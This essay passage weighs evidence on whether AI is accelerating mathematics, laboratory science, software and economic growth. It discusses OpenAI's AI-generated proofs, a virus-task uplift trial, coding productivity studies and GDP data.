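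A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Experts have not read all the remaining manuscripts, so the small number of withdrawals does not show that the rest are sound. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven were relevant and found a Lean proof for only one.

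About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

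A proof checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs, guarantees less than it seems to. The best-studied case is OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to produce a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for the computing.

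*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the written proof and finds that the two prove some steps differently. In one step, for example, the written proof claims a stronger bound than the code establishes. An AI system that translates a proof can replace a faulty argument with a sound one. When the researchers gave Astra a false proof of a true statement, it returned a correct proof in Lean. They don't say that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, and the Lean code still supports the theorem. But anyone who wants to learn from the written argument has to check it separately.

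In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct but have so far gained hardly any understanding from its 166 pages. Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures a related weakness in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of proofs. A mathematician who needs the same argument twice usually proves it once and refers back to it. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the shortening this makes possible, compared with 73% in Lean's main library. Part of the gap comes from automated tools that write long proofs, but without them the figures are still 55% and 86%.

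Whether people can understand a proof matters for acceleration because the growth models assume that each discovery helps produce later ones. A theorem whose proof nobody can follow adds to the number of results without giving human mathematicians new methods. The loss would be smaller if AI systems can build on such proofs more easily than people do, which they might.

It is also unclear how much time the AI saved. Mathematicians were already close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and two of them accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August used recent ideas from other people's papers without proper credit. If people would have reached a result a year later without the AI, then the AI sped up progress on that problem by one year, however famous the problem is.

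Larger claims followed on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* lists a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript private for about a month. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the rules of the million-dollar prize for this problem explicitly exclude the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced. These disputes will take longer to settle than the proofs took to write, so human checking already limits how quickly mathematicians can absorb the work.

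### Laboratory science

Credit is even harder to assign in experimental work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, since Claude may have added an important step to work that was already well advanced. In that case, the discovery is evidence that Claude is a useful assistant, but not that a machine can replace four years of research.

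The division of labour is clearer in a project that OpenAI described in November. Thousands of agents analysed a dataset that records how switching off different genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Each agent studied one gene, searched the literature and proposed explanations. OpenAI's team estimates, in a passage quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion, that people doing this one gene at a time would need between several months and a year. The agents reproduced known findings, and their judgments of which leads were new and valuable agreed with those of experts who did not know the source. However, they produced a list of experiments worth doing, which somebody still has to carry out.

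The best controlled evidence on physical laboratory work is less encouraging. In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices tried tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people who could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

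The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few participants in either group succeeded. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this difference could still be due to chance. Combining the results, participants with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have improved greatly since the trial. It tested beginners, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. The results suggest that good written advice was not enough to make up for missing practical skill.

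### Science as a whole

Single discoveries can't show whether science in general is speeding up. Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences and identified those that used AI methods, from early machine learning to language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier.

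These comparisons are between different scientists. Those with more money, better data or more ambition may adopt AI first, and they would have published more anyway.

The same study found that AI-assisted research covers a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research, and that papers building on the same work engage with one another about 22% less. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. If so, researchers would duplicate more of one another's work, which would lower λ in the idea production function. The effect is small so far, but most of the papers come from a period when people still chose nearly all the questions.

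A direct measurement of invention would be more useful, and in late 2024 a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appeared to provide one. It reported that an industrial laboratory had given an AI tool to about 1,000 materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper, but in May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from public view. The episode is not evidence about AI's real effect on materials science, but it shows how easily people can accept a precise figure when many have been waiting for one.

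EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports newer, hypothetical estimates by the economist Benjamin Jones and co-authors. If AI did all research work that requires no physical activity, output would rise up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Wide use of current AI could double output in some fields.

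Weak links can explain the gap. If physical work took as long as before and everything else took no time, a fourfold gain would mean that physical work originally took up a quarter of a project's time, and a 15-fold gain would mean that it took up about 7%. Either gain would happen only once unless AI and robots also kept making the physical work faster.

Noahpinion is more hopeful and argues that AI will almost eliminate the time scientists spend on theory. But it also describes this stage of the cycle between theory and experiment as typically short, so removing it would save little time. Its stronger argument is that many agents can pursue many questions at once, which would increase the number of discoveries even if each took as long as before.

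### From more code to more software

Programming is the occupation that has used AI most, and researchers can follow the work from a programmer's keyboard to the finished product.

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

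A follow-up with newer tools suggested that AI saved time instead. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. By then, many programmers were withholding tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, so METR considered the results unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. Such trials will be harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

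Faster work today can also make later work slower. Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code remained more complicated and triggered more automated warnings, and He and colleagues found that these problems helped slow the projects down.

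Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have made the releases better, but downloads would probably have risen more if users had valued the improvements highly.

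One would expect this pattern if writing code was never the main obstacle. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it, and persuade people to use it. A measure taken early in this process will therefore exaggerate AI's effect on what people finally receive.

### Growth figures and the claim that the singularity is here

The American economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025, the last full year on record, and the world economy by a little over 3%, both ordinary rates. Output per hour worked in American business rose by between 2% and 3%, depending on the estimate. That is faster than the average of about 1.5% between 2005 and 2019, but no faster than the rate of about 3% during the internet boom.

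Even this improvement may not be due to AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, the economist Jason Furman says that spending on AI buildings and equipment and rising share prices have clearly supported demand. He also sees early but debatable signs that AI has made the economy slightly more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never contribute to a discovery, so a rise in GDP could be as misleading as the lack of one.

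Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much stronger claim in a lecture during the October 2026 meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). His evidence was that AI had begun to solve hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. He expects discoveries to improve technology and infrastructure, allowing people to build more capable AI.

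Clark is describing the start of a process, so ordinary growth figures do not refute him, but they do not support him either. His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. The acceleration he describes requires machines that can make discoveries, but to show that it has begun, he would also need evidence that these discoveries are making the next round of AI arrive sooner, both inside and outside AI laboratories.

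Clark also mentioned a scenario in which American GDP reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up from $30.8 trillion. This appears to be Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, since their 32% gain on top of four years of 2% growth gives the same figure. Hardly any of that gain comes from faster invention, so the scenario does not illustrate the feedback between discovery and technology that he was arguing for.

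### Why the effects would arrive late

Drug development shows how long a discovery can take to reach patients. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a target and design a molecule against a fatal lung disease in about 18 months. The first volunteer received the drug, rentosertib, in 2021. A 12-week trial in 71 patients had promising results, published in 2025, but larger trials have to confirm them before regulators can approve the drug. If the whole process takes ten years, choosing the target and designing the molecule instantly would save only 15% of the time.

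AI could help more by choosing better molecules. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would still take years.

Other inventions bring their larger benefits only after people reorganise their work. Power companies began selling electricity in the 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and reached about half only around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

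Such reorganisation can even lower measured productivity for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. A company that spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its procedures records the wages as a cost, but the statistics mostly don't count the new procedures as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the investment and too high later, when the new procedures help the company produce more.

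The delay may also end abruptly. According to EconoTimes, Alexander Imas and co-authors distinguish two thresholds in a different paper from the one on research output. The first is competence at individual tasks, such as writing or coding, which gradually changes wages, prices and the division of work but leaves the structure of industries roughly the same. The second is the ability of AI agents to coordinate within a firm. Economists usually explain the size of firms partly by the cost of coordinating people, so a large fall in that cost could let some firms grow far larger. Imas and co-authors argue that employment, wages and market concentration could then change suddenly.

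If they are right, slow change today is poor evidence against fast change later. But their second threshold concerns how production is organised. A sudden reorganisation would be another jump in level unless it also kept speeding up invention.

A small effect of AI on productivity growth would also take years to detect, because growth varies a lot from year to year. If growth typically differs from its long-run average by one percentage point, an extra half point a year from AI would take about 16 years to stand out clearly from normal variation, whereas an extra three points would stand out in the first year. Current figures can therefore rule out a very large effect on output in 2025, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none or show whether a small effect is the beginning of a large one.

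However, long delays shouldn't be used indefinitely to explain a lack of visible gains. Delays differ between industries, and software has some of the shortest because it needs no clinical trials and users can install a new program within minutes of its release. An AI-driven rise in useful output should therefore appear in software years before it appears in medicine or energy. The small rise in releases and the flat downloads thus count against the hypothesis more than anything in the GDP figures.
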